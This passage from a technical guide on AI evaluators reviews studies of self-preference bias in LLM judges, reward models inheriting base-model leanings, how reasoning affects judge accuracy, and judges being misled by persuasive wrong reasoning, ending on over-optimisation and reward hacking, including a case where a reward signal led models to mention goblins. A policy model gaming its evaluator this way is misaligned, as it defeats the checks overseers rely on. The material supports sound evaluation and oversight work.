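7. **Keep sampling after launch.** Have people label a small random share of the accepted verdicts every week, since the review queue alone will never reveal confident mistakes. Repeat the procedure whenever the policy, the judge or its prompt changes. A change of hosting provider is also a reason to repeat it, because Xu found that the same model's error rates depended on which service ran it.

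## Whether an evaluator favours answers from its own model family

An evaluator's error rate can depend on which model wrote the answers. One possible cause is self-preference, an evaluator's tendency to rate answers from its own model or model family higher than their quality warrants. Self-preference would distort leaderboards, and it would weaken oversight when a developer uses one model to check another from the same family.

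### Why the raw rate misleads

The simplest measure is how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's. A judge that does so 67% of the time looks biased, but if its answers really are better 60% of the time, the excess is only 7 points. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this excess into two parts:

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − m)

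Here a is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. The average probability that the judge votes for its own answer is u when that answer is worse and m when it is better. With a = 0.60, u = 0.40 and m = 0.85, the bias is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. The first term is the share of votes that wrongly favour the judge's own answer, and the second is the share that wrongly go against it. These errors can cancel out. If m fell to 0.73, the bias would be about zero, although the judge would still vote for its own answer 40% of the time when that answer was worse.

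Researchers therefore often look at u alone, but this also misleads, because a model tends to write worse answers to questions it finds hard. If a judge overlooks the word "each" in the question about Tim's streaming bill, it will answer 42 dollars itself. When it later compares 42 with the correct 34, it will probably choose 42 again, whichever model wrote it. A judge that guesses because it can't tell the two answers apart will have a u of 50% without favouring either model.

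### Comparing the judge's mistakes with another model's

Roytburg and colleagues control for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's. Call the judge's answer J, the other model's answer K and a better reference answer R. For questions on which J and K are both worse than R, they calculate

surplus = average of [ P(judge picks J over R) − P(judge picks K over R) ]

The judge sees each pair in both orders. If several models gave inferior answers, the second term is their average. A judge that is merely bad at a question should overrate both answers equally, so its surplus should be zero.

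This makes a large difference for Llama-3.1-8B. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, it gave its own inferior answers 39.1% of its vote. It gave other models' inferior answers about 32%, or 6.8 points less.

On average, the surplus was 89.6% smaller than the raw rate, and Roytburg and colleagues attribute that share of measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty. But the raw rate is inflated because it counts every vote for an inferior answer as bias, so even an impartial judge that makes mistakes scores well above zero. The average also includes reductions of more than 100%, from judges that voted for other models' inferior answers more often than for their own. Capping each reduction at 100% gives an average of about 85%. The results of about half of the experiments lost statistical significance.

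Some bias remains, particularly in larger models. The table shows results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Judge | Wrong answers by the judge | Vote for its own wrong answer | Surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173 | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 111 | 52.8% | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70 | 60.0% | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66 | 67.6% | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 |
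| Llama-3.2-3B | 210 | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 145 | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 109 | 46.8% | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 |

Llama-3.3-70B gave 65% of its vote to its own wrong answers and about 42% to other models' wrong answers, so authorship could decide which answer won. The trend with size is less regular on coding problems, where Qwen2.5-32B's surplus was only 0.5 points.

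A judge can show a surplus without recognising its own writing. If it wrongly believes that the answer is C, it will support its own C and reject another model's equally wrong B. To test for this, the researchers repeated the test using only other models that had given the same wrong answer. The results were noisier but consistent with the main ones, so such beliefs probably don't explain the whole surplus.

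The matching is weaker for open-ended tasks, where "inferior" means only that other language models preferred the reference. GPT-4 had a surplus of about −18 to −23 points on news summaries, which may reflect differences in quality rather than a strong bias against itself. The models it was compared with included the newer Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

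Calling this "uncertainty" also goes beyond the evidence. A small surplus shows that a judge favours other models' inferior answers almost as often as its own. It may be guessing, or it may be confidently making the same mistake as those models. The judges' votes were about as uncertain for their own answers as for other models' (a correlation of 0.85), so authorship hardly changed a judge's confidence, but this doesn't show whether that confidence was high or low.

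The surplus matters for a leaderboard, because it measures an advantage that competitors don't get. For a model that checks its own work, the raw rate matters. If Llama-3.1-8B gives 39% of its vote to its own inferior answers, many of them will pass the check, whether the cause is favouritism or an inability to tell that they are worse. Having the judge reason before its verdict did not reliably reduce the surplus, and increased it for some Qwen models.

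### Studies that find larger effects

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20 judges tested, scored the judges' answers to 100 AlpacaEval requests. Answers within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale counted as equal. The researchers measured how often each judge chose its own answer whichever order the two answers appeared in, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when other models had written both.

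| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.598 | 0.418 | +0.181 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.020 | 0.080 | −0.060 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 judges favoured themselves, nine favoured other models and three were close to neutral. A 31-point difference would seriously distort a ranking, and so would Claude's 23-point difference in the other direction. Users can't assume that every judge favours itself, and subtracting a fixed amount from each judge's scores for its own answers would make some rankings worse.

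These differences may include more than self-preference, because the baseline corrects for position bias but not for style. Yang and colleagues argue that it removes a judge's general taste in style. However, either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so a preference for either one cancels out. The baseline then equals half the rate at which the judge picks the same answer when their order is swapped. A judge that likes long, structured answers and also writes them will therefore appear to favour itself.

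The equal-quality labels are uncertain too. The two scoring models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66, and human experts agreed with the division into equal and unequal pairs in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. If LongCat's answers were slightly better than their ratings indicated, some of its apparent bias is accurate judgment of quality.

Llama-3.1-8B has a small positive surplus on AlpacaEval in the study by Roytburg and colleagues but a negative difference here. Its baseline of 0.080 means that it chose the same answer in both orders in only about 16% of pairs. Counting only those pairs leaves little information about this judge, whereas averaging its probabilities over both orders uses every comparison.

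Fewer studies have tested whether judges favour related models than whether they favour their own answers. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that process images and text write 54,000 image captions and score their own and one another's. They adjusted for how harshly each judge scored, then compared the judges' scores for the same model's captions. All 12 scored their own captions higher than the average judge did. Some related models, including members of the LLaVA family, also favoured one another, possibly because they share components and training data. The study measured preference in standard deviations, which show how unusual a judge's score was among the 12 but not how many points the preference added.

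*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, also holds the answer fixed and compares a judge's ranking with that of a panel of outside judges. Self-preference persisted after corrections for position and generous scoring, and removing the scoring rubric did not weaken it. On average, judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as answers they had written themselves. But the family average includes judges rating their own answers, so it can't show whether a judge also favours answers written by the other model in its family.

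*Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this problem by using judges that never score their own outputs. It also measures how much the family effect changes after accounting for the probability that a judge assigns to an answer's words. This tests a leading explanation of self-preference, that judges favour text to which they assign high probability. If that explanation is right, family preference should be common, because related models tend to assign high probability to the same text. Relatives should benefit less if self-preference instead requires judges to recognise their own work. The paper also cites two earlier studies that found family preference, one of which adjusted for answer quality.

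### What authorship labels do

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the experiment by having models select story elements instead of writing text. Ten models each chose 20 elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale. Each model's choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

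Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. After the researchers controlled for the quality of selections and the severity of judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. This is good evidence against a preference for a model's own choices, but weak evidence about a preference for its own style, because the selections had no style.

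The researchers told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or from "another language model", and half of these labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and the true author made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "own". Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised scores for "own" selections and lowered them for "other" selections. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly raised "own" scores, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered "other" scores.

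The effect was smaller and less uniform for research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

In the medical study, by contrast, revealing the models' identities reduced self-preference by about 8%. The two results are compatible, because revealing a model's identity also lets its reputation influence the judge. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores from all three commercial judges and "Gemini" lowered them. Developers should still remove authorship labels, including phrases such as "your previous answer" in systems that have a model revise its own work, because doing so takes almost no effort. But removing labels does not remove any preference that comes from the text itself.

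### What scalar reward models inherit

A scalar reward model doesn't write answers, so Malik and colleagues tested whether it favours answers from the language model it was built on. They collected eight models' answers to 977 prompts and converted each reward model's scores into ranks, because raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen each ranked their own base model's answers somewhat higher than the other reward models did. All of them ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain the result.

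The training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which contains answers from a Tulu model, ranked Tulu's answers higher than those trained on Skywork's data did. The base model's influence remained within each dataset. The researchers call the effect slight and report it in ranks, so it can't be compared with the surpluses of generative judges.

Reward models can also inherit preferences from pretraining that don't depend on who wrote the answer. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible one-token answer. Models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships,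 such as "love" and "family". On average, relationship words took five of the top ten places for Gemma-based models, and achievement words took none. For Llama-based models the averages were 3.7 and 2.3.

The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models gave these words, even before any instruction training. To compare two language models, they used a score related to the implicit reward described earlier. If the models give a word the probabilities p and q, the score is

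½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps very rare words from dominating. Suppose the probability of "Freedom" rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and the probability of a meaningless token rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion. The token has the larger log ratio (6.9 versus 1.4), but its weighted score is almost zero, while "Freedom" has a weighted score of 0.35. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in the direction of Llama.

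Preference training reduced the difference but did not always remove it. Christian and colleagues trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same 77,000 pairs with the same settings. The gap narrowed early, then stayed about the same for the last two-thirds of training. With a second dataset, the two models came close together after roughly 100,000 pairs, but Qwen-based models still differed from both. The study used one-word answers, which are far from ordinary use, and did not test whether reward models favour their base model's text. But it shows that two reward models built from the same base model can share leanings that did not come from their preference data.

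### Shared ancestry helps training and weakens checking

The PPO experiments described earlier suggest that it is safer to train a policy with a reward model from its own line than with an unrelated one, even if the reward model inherits its base model's leanings. Malik and colleagues built some of the reward models on Tulu, the policy's own line, and others on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table pairs reward models that had the same preference data and training settings. Where it gives a range, the range covers two reward models.

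| Preference data | Reward model built on | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 selection | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 59.1–60.0 | 53.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.3 |
| Tulu | Llama Instruct | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork | Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork | Llama Instruct | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |

The policy scored 54.1 before training. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 of the policy's answers, yet the policies trained with them improved least. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the original policy did not close the gap.

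The Llama-based models could therefore judge Tulu's existing answers well. The difficulty may arise during training, when the policy starts to write answers unlike its earlier ones, but the experiments don't test this explanation. The evidence comes from one policy and three Llama-based reward models. Tulu and Llama Instruct both start from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the result concerns whether the reward model and the policy share later training. It doesn't show what happens when the two start from different companies' pretrained models.

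An evaluator from the policy's own model family is at a disadvantage when checking the policy's work. Suppose a policy gets 100 answers out of 1,000 wrong. An unrelated evaluator that misses 20% of errors lets 20 through. A related evaluator may be just as capable in general but have learned the same falsehoods that caused half of the errors. It then misses those 50, plus 20% of the other 50, and lets 60 through. This can happen even if the evaluator doesn't favour the policy, so removing authorship labels or disguising the writing style wouldn't help.

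*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), a study of errors that a model repeats when asked again, offers some direct evidence. It trained probes to detect wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B with the help of a second model's activations. A second model from a different series worked better than one of the same size from Qwen2.5-7B's own series. Within that series, larger second models worked better than smaller ones, so size can partly make up for a lack of independence. The comparison used one answering model and only a few second models.

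A reward model from the policy's own model family can therefore be better for training, while an evaluator from an unrelated family is better for checking the result. The developer needs both, because a reward model that shares the policy's blind spots gives no signal to correct them, and a final evaluator from the same family with the same blind spots will miss the resulting errors.

### Step-level verifiers

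A literature search found no published test of whether step-level verifiers are more lenient towards steps written by related models. The closest study, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), separately examines how models check their own solutions, those of related models and those of other families, but it covers whole solutions rather than individual steps. In calibration results on MATH-500, the Qwen team's verifier was more overconfident about Llama models than about Qwen models, but the Llama models also solved fewer problems, so the results don't show whether model family affected its scores.

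A developer can adapt the test by Roytburg and colleagues to steps:

1. **Match the errors.** Collect wrong steps from a related and an unrelated model on the same problems, and pair steps that make the same mistake, such as pricing Tim's bundle at 8 dollars. Have people confirm that the earlier steps are correct.

2. **Compare acceptance rates.** Count how often the verifier accepts the wrong steps in each group. With about 390 steps per group, there is an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50%. Pairing usually reduces the number needed.

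3. **Repeat the comparison with valid steps.** If the verifier scores all of the related model's steps higher, a separate cut-off for each answering model may be enough. If it is lenient only towards the wrong ones, changing the cut-off won't solve the problem.

4. **Remove the style.** Have a third model rewrite every step in the same plain style, check that the mathematics hasn't changed, and score the steps again. If the difference disappears, the verifier was responding to familiar wording. If it remains, the verifier probably shares the related model's mistakes, and an evaluator from another family is the better remedy.

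## Whether a judge should reason before it decides

Switching to another model family can reduce a judge's errors, and so can letting the same model reason at length before its verdict. Many current models have an optional mode for this.

A judge's verdicts are usually more accurate when it works through the question itself before deciding. For example, it could work through the question about Tim's streaming bill before choosing between 34 and 42 dollars. Reading another model's reasoning, such as the steps that led it to 42, often makes the judge less accurate.

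### When the judge reasons for itself

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, used three Qwen3 models as judges with reasoning mode on and off, so each model's weights were the same in both settings. The judges compared pairs of answers from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The table shows overall accuracy.

| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Tokens used, on versus off |
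|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0 | 78.4 | 19.1 times as many |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0 | 86.5 | 6.3 times as many |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 6.4 times as many |

Even with reasoning off, the judges wrote a short explanation before the verdict because the prompt asked for one. The experiment therefore compares a short explanation with a long one.

Most of the gain came from maths and code. On safety and knowledge questions, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In one maths pair, the problem was to find how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The judge chose the wrong answer when reasoning was off, because that answer's explanations were more detailed. When it reasoned first, it did the calculation (7 + 1 = 8) and chose correctly.

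By contrast, on a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the reasoning judge focused on side issues, such as which arm to test, and chose the wrong answer. The judge that gave a brief explanation chose the right answer, but partly because that answer was more detailed and settled on a single option, reasons that have little to do with medicine.

Subramanian tested newer models and had them output only a verdict and a probability, so "off" here means no written explanation at all.

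| Test | GPT-5.6, off | GPT-5.6, on | Qwen3.5-4B, off | Qwen3.5-4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 84.4 | 93.1 | 65.6 | 84.0 |
| LLMBar | 87.8 | 89.6 | 67.3 | 84.7 |
| RewardBench 2, best of 4 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 72.3 | 85.0 |
| PPE, best of 16 | 74.4 | 91.2 | not run | not run |

On JudgeBench, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning, even though a 4,000-token limit cut off Qwen's reasoning in 63% of cases and forced a verdict. But Qwen was slow, taking a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop.

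Reasoning made no difference when GPT-5.6 predicted how helpful people would find an answer. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human ratings whether or not it reasoned first. This fits the pattern in the Qwen3 results, since a judge has nothing definite to check when it rates helpfulness.

When a judge must check many answers to the same question, a developer can pay for the reasoning once. On the PPE test, GPT-5.6 reasoned once per question to produce a reference answer, and a fast decision model called Jev checked all 16 candidates against it. This method selected a correct answer for 90.8% of questions and cost about half a cent per question. When GPT-5.6 reasoned about every candidate instead, it scored 91.2% and cost about 8 cents per question. The benchmark results showed that using a reference answer suits questions with a single final answer and can do harm on other kinds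 of questions.

### Deciding when to pay for reasoning

Zhang and colleagues tried to save tokens by asking Qwen3 judges whether they needed to reason about each pair. The answer was yes for at least 99.5% of pairs, so this saved almost no tokens.

They therefore trained a separate router, called RACER, to make the choice. The router is a small neural network that receives a numerical summary of the question and both answers. For about 40,000 labelled pairs, the researchers recorded whether the judge was right in each mode and how many tokens it used. Training then looks for the policy that solves

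maximise average accuracy, subject to average cost ≤ C

where a cost of 1 is a judgment without reasoning. The constraint acts like a price on tokens. If the price is 0.02 per unit of cost and reasoning raises the cost from 1 to 6, reasoning is worthwhile only where it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than 5 × 0.02, or 10 percentage points.

A router trained on one mix of questions may do badly on another. To guard against this, RACER gives extra weight to the training examples it handles worst:

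weight ∝ e^((average reward − reward) / τ)

The reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. With τ = 1, the setting used in the main benchmark tests, a wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as a correct one. A similar formula can give extra weight to examples that take more computation, which helps the router stay within budget when new questions need longer reasoning.

In one test, the RACER router chose between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a Llama reasoning model of the same size distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The plain model scored 67.3%, and the reasoning model scored 79.9% at 4.1 times the cost. RACER scored 80.9% at 2.9 times the plain model's cost, while choosing at random scored 76.1% at a slightly higher cost than RACER. Routing can beat constant reasoning because reasoning turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones, and a good router avoids some of those errors.

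RACER beat the other trained routers by only 0.6 to 1.1 points, and with two of the three Qwen3 judges it also used slightly more compute than its closest competitor. It was not compared with a fixed rule such as "reason about maths and code only". A developer whose tasks are already labelled by type should try that rule first, since it needs no training data.

### Position bias and the spread of scores

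Reasoning also made GPT-5.6 less sensitive to the order of the answers. In Subramanian's JudgeBench results, swapping the answers flipped 9.7% of its verdicts without reasoning and 1.4% with it. More accurate judges usually flip less anyway. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate across eight judges on LLMBar, although one of the stronger judges still flipped 14.7% of its verdicts. But GPT-5.6's errors fell by just over half while its flips fell by about six-sevenths, which suggests that reasoning reduces position bias more than one would expect from the gain in accuracy.

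Its expected calibration error also fell, from 0.075 to 0.038, but this comparison is less certain because the reasoning mode ran on fewer of the benchmarks. Reasoning also does not reduce every bias, as it had no reliable effect on self-preference in the tests described earlier.

These differences make it risky to apply a published bias figure to a judge running in a different reasoning mode. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large study of judges, turned off built-in reasoning in every model that had it and warns that its results may not hold with reasoning on.

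Reasoning can also remove useful detail from a judge's scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that when a judge's score was the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, the judge did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. This is probably because a judge that has reasoned puts almost all its probability on one verdict token. The models tested were from early 2025 or before, and in newer results the gains from reasoning are large enough to outweigh this loss on tasks that need checking.

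A finer scale can restore some of the detail. When Subramanian asked judges to score 16 answers from 1 to 6, 10 to 15 of them tied for the top score on average, depending on the judge. On a scale from 1 to 100, the number fell to between 2 and 4.

### When the judge reads the candidate's reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, gave judges an answer either alone or with the reasoning that had produced it. The questions came from two factual datasets and two maths datasets. Judges replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. They could not reason before replying, so their own reasoning did not affect the results.

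The table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. "Accepted" is the share of answers the judge called certain, and "agreement" is how often its verdict matched the truth. Each cell gives the figure without the candidate's reasoning, then with it.

| Judge | Answers written by | Answers that were correct | Accepted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 63.8 → 93.6 | 54.6 → 41.2 |
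| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 55.8 → 35.4 | 63.4 → 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 23.2% | 43.0 → 18.8 | 75.8 → 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 52.8 → 91.6 | 88.0 → 51.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46.4% | 48.8 → 69.8 | 90.0 → 55.8 |

Reasoning first made Qwen3-8B accept more answers and made it even worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Without reasoning, it accepted 76% of the correct answers and 57% of the wrong ones. With reasoning, it accepted 99% and 91%. The reasoning is often coherent even when it starts from a mistake. In one example, a model placed a Green Day song on the wrong album and then built a consistent story about who appeared in the video.

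The stronger judges mostly became stricter when they read Qwen3-8B's reasoning, which can look like an improvement because 76.8% of its answers were wrong. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than that, but it accepted only 56% of the correct answers, down from 91%.

On these questions, DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled all six judges that read it, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. Tu and colleagues suggest that the model's wrong answers come with unusually plausible arguments. If so, the problem could grow as the models being judged improve.

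On easy maths problems, the same habit looks like an improvement. When the reasoning was included, Qwen3-8B's agreement on a set of grade-school problems rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. However, 94% of the answers were correct, and the judge accepted 99% of them. On 140 harder problems with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, including the reasoning lowered its agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 52.9% to 63.6%.

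To find out what the judges were responding to, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Placed at the start, these sentences cut Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate from 91% to 61% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%. Placed at the end, they cut Qwen3-8B's rate only to 86%. Drops as large as those from the first placement suggest that the judges' decisions depend a good deal on how smoothly the reasoning reads, though a judge might reasonably distrust a model that wanders off the subject.

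The wording of the task may exaggerate the effect, because a judge that had to say whether it was "certain" might change its reply after only a small change in confidence. The study also leaves open whether a judge that reasons for itself would resist a bad argument. It used prompted general models, whereas the whole-answer evaluators described earlier were trained on labelled chains and made good use of them. For a prompted judge that only has to decide whether a final answer is right, the safer default is to hide the candidate's reasoning unless a local test shows that including it helps. If the judge must also assess whether the reasoning is sound, it has to see that reasoning.

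A judge may still favor a reasoning model when the reasoning is hidden. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred the reasoning model's story in 55.2% of comparisons, while a judge preferred it in 59 of 60 pairs. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, so style may explain part of the gap.

### Whether the written reasons explain the verdict

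A judge's reasons are useful to a reviewer only if they are sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested judges' reasons on HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs for which people had recorded both a preference and their reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the main arguments from each human critique and each judge's critique and measured the overlap. Even when the verdict was correct, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge.

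Gemini graded its own critiques as well as the others', so bias towards its own may partly explain its lower figure. In a small sample, the grading method agreed with human labels on 45 of 49 critiques, compared with 36 when Gemini had no human critique for reference.

The paper's explanation is that a choice between two answers rewards guessing. If a judge finds the decisive flaw in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses. In a maths problem with thousands of possible answers, a guess almost never succeeds, so a correct answer is stronger evidence of sound reasoning.

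Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split the human reasons in HelpSteer3 into separate points, usually three to seven per pair. A judge lists its five main reasons before its verdict, and another model matches them to the human points, using each reason only once. The resulting measure, which they call rationale consistency, is the share of the human points that the judge found:

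rationale consistency = average of (matched points / human points)

One prompt asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called "Tips". OpenAI's o3 and its smaller model o3-mini both chose the same answer as the human expert. The larger model noticed that the other answer broke the character limit and never named the game, and it found three of the expert's four points. The smaller model praised the emoji and the clear labels but found none of the expert's points. Across the test, the two models reached similarly accurate verdicts, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

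The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4. A judge may give a valid reason that the human expert left out, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons were wrong. The measure is more trustworthy for comparing models, because replacing the model that did the matching hardly changed the scores, and the ranking was similar on creative writing, where different people had supplied the reasons (rank correlation 0.85).

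Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with bad reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that hides its goals. Their evidence shows that the reasons were poor. It doesn't show that the judge was hiding a goal, or what caused the verdict. A judge could choose an answer because it is longer and then write a sound reason for the choice, and this would count as a success in both papers. Testing whether the reasons caused the verdict would require changing them and checking whether the verdict changes too.

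### What training on the reasons changes

Training that rewards only correct verdicts can make a judge's reasons worse. Wang and colleagues found that this training lowered a judge's rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. This matches the earlier result in which a judge's accuracy on individual criteria fell while its verdicts improved.

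They then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a reward for the reasons, so a judge had to get both right. The reward for the reasons is higher when the important points come early. If a human made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the judge's fourth and fifth reasons match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

With this reward, rationale consistency rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Verdicts also improved, with a 30-billion-parameter judge scoring 82.0 on JudgeBench and 87.1 on RM-Bench, compared with 75.7 and 84.9 after training on verdicts alone. But on creative writing, the judge's rationale consistency was only 0.25, up from 0.24 before training, so its reasons improved mostly on the kind of data it had trained on. Rewarding the reasons alone failed because the judge learned to give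 verdicts that contradicted them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives the judge a bonus when a correct verdict comes with a critique that resembles the human one. Most training examples have no human critique, so a second model learns from those that have one and predicts the bonus for the rest. The judge's average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match the seven scores it lists.) The critiques also became more pointed, using words such as "incorrect" more often and words such as "comprehensive" less often. A simpler version, which gave the bonus only where human critiques existed, did worse than rewarding verdicts alone.

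Both papers take their human reasons from HelpSteer3, so a developer in a specialised field would need to collect new ones. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that reasoning judges can also give a policy a better training signal, though the next section shows how a policy can exploit them.

### Counting flips on local data

A developer can test whether reasoning is worth the extra compute by running the same judge on the same items with and without it. The comparison should include how many correct verdicts became wrong with reasoning, because the change in accuracy shows only the net effect.

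1. **Collect labelled pairs.** Use at least 300 pairs from the task itself, with labels that come from people or from a program that can check the answer.

2. **Run both modes.** Keep the prompt and the output format the same, apart from the reasoning. Judge each pair in both orders and average the results, so that position bias does not show up as an effect of reasoning.

3. **Measure the noise.** Run one mode twice and count the verdicts that change by themselves. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats this consistency across repeated runs as a separate property of a judge. If two identical runs differ on 16 pairs, a dozen verdicts spoiled by reasoning may be mostly noise.

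4. **Count the flips in each direction.** Suppose reasoning corrects 30 wrong verdicts out of 300 and spoils 12 correct ones. The net gain is 18 verdicts, or 6 points. McNemar's exact test asks how often a fair coin tossed 42 times would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 12. The answer is 0.8%, so the gain is unlikely to be chance. With 90 corrected and 72 spoiled, the net gain would be the same, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

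5. **Set a minimum gain in advance.** With a very consistent judge, even a handful of changed verdicts can be statistically significant, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) points out. That study counts a change as a bias only if it exceeds a set margin, normally 5 verdicts in 100. The same approach works for deciding whether an improvement is large enough to matter.

6. **Work out the price.** If reasoning adds 1,500 tokens per pair, the 300 pairs take 450,000 extra tokens, or 25,000 for each verdict gained. Do the sum separately for each type of task, and switch reasoning off where the spoiled verdicts roughly match the corrected ones.

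7. **Test the candidate's reasoning separately.** Take equal numbers of correct and wrong answers and have the judge assess each one with and without the reasoning that produced it. Report the share accepted in each group. If the judge accepts more of both, it is finding the answers more persuasive without getting better at telling them apart.

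## How each evaluator holds up when a model is optimised against it

An evaluator that accepts persuasive wrong answers does more damage in training than in a test, because a policy rewarded for such answers learns to write more of them. The evaluator's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation. Reward hacking is when a policy raises its score by exploiting a particular weakness in the evaluator.

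OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a mild case in the company's own products. A reward signal favoured mentions of goblins and similar creatures, and models began to bring them up where they didn't belong. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees noticed the same habit in that model.

### Why a fixed test set misses the problem

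Suppose a reward model gives a very high score to any answer about Tim's streaming bill that ends with a neat table of costs, even if the total is wrong. If one answer in 1,000 has such a table, a test set of 500 answers will probably contain none. When a program picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, there is a 1.6% chance that at least one of them has the table. With 1,000 answers, the chance is 63%. Reinforcement learning can make the policy write such tables more often, and by the end of training every answer may have one.

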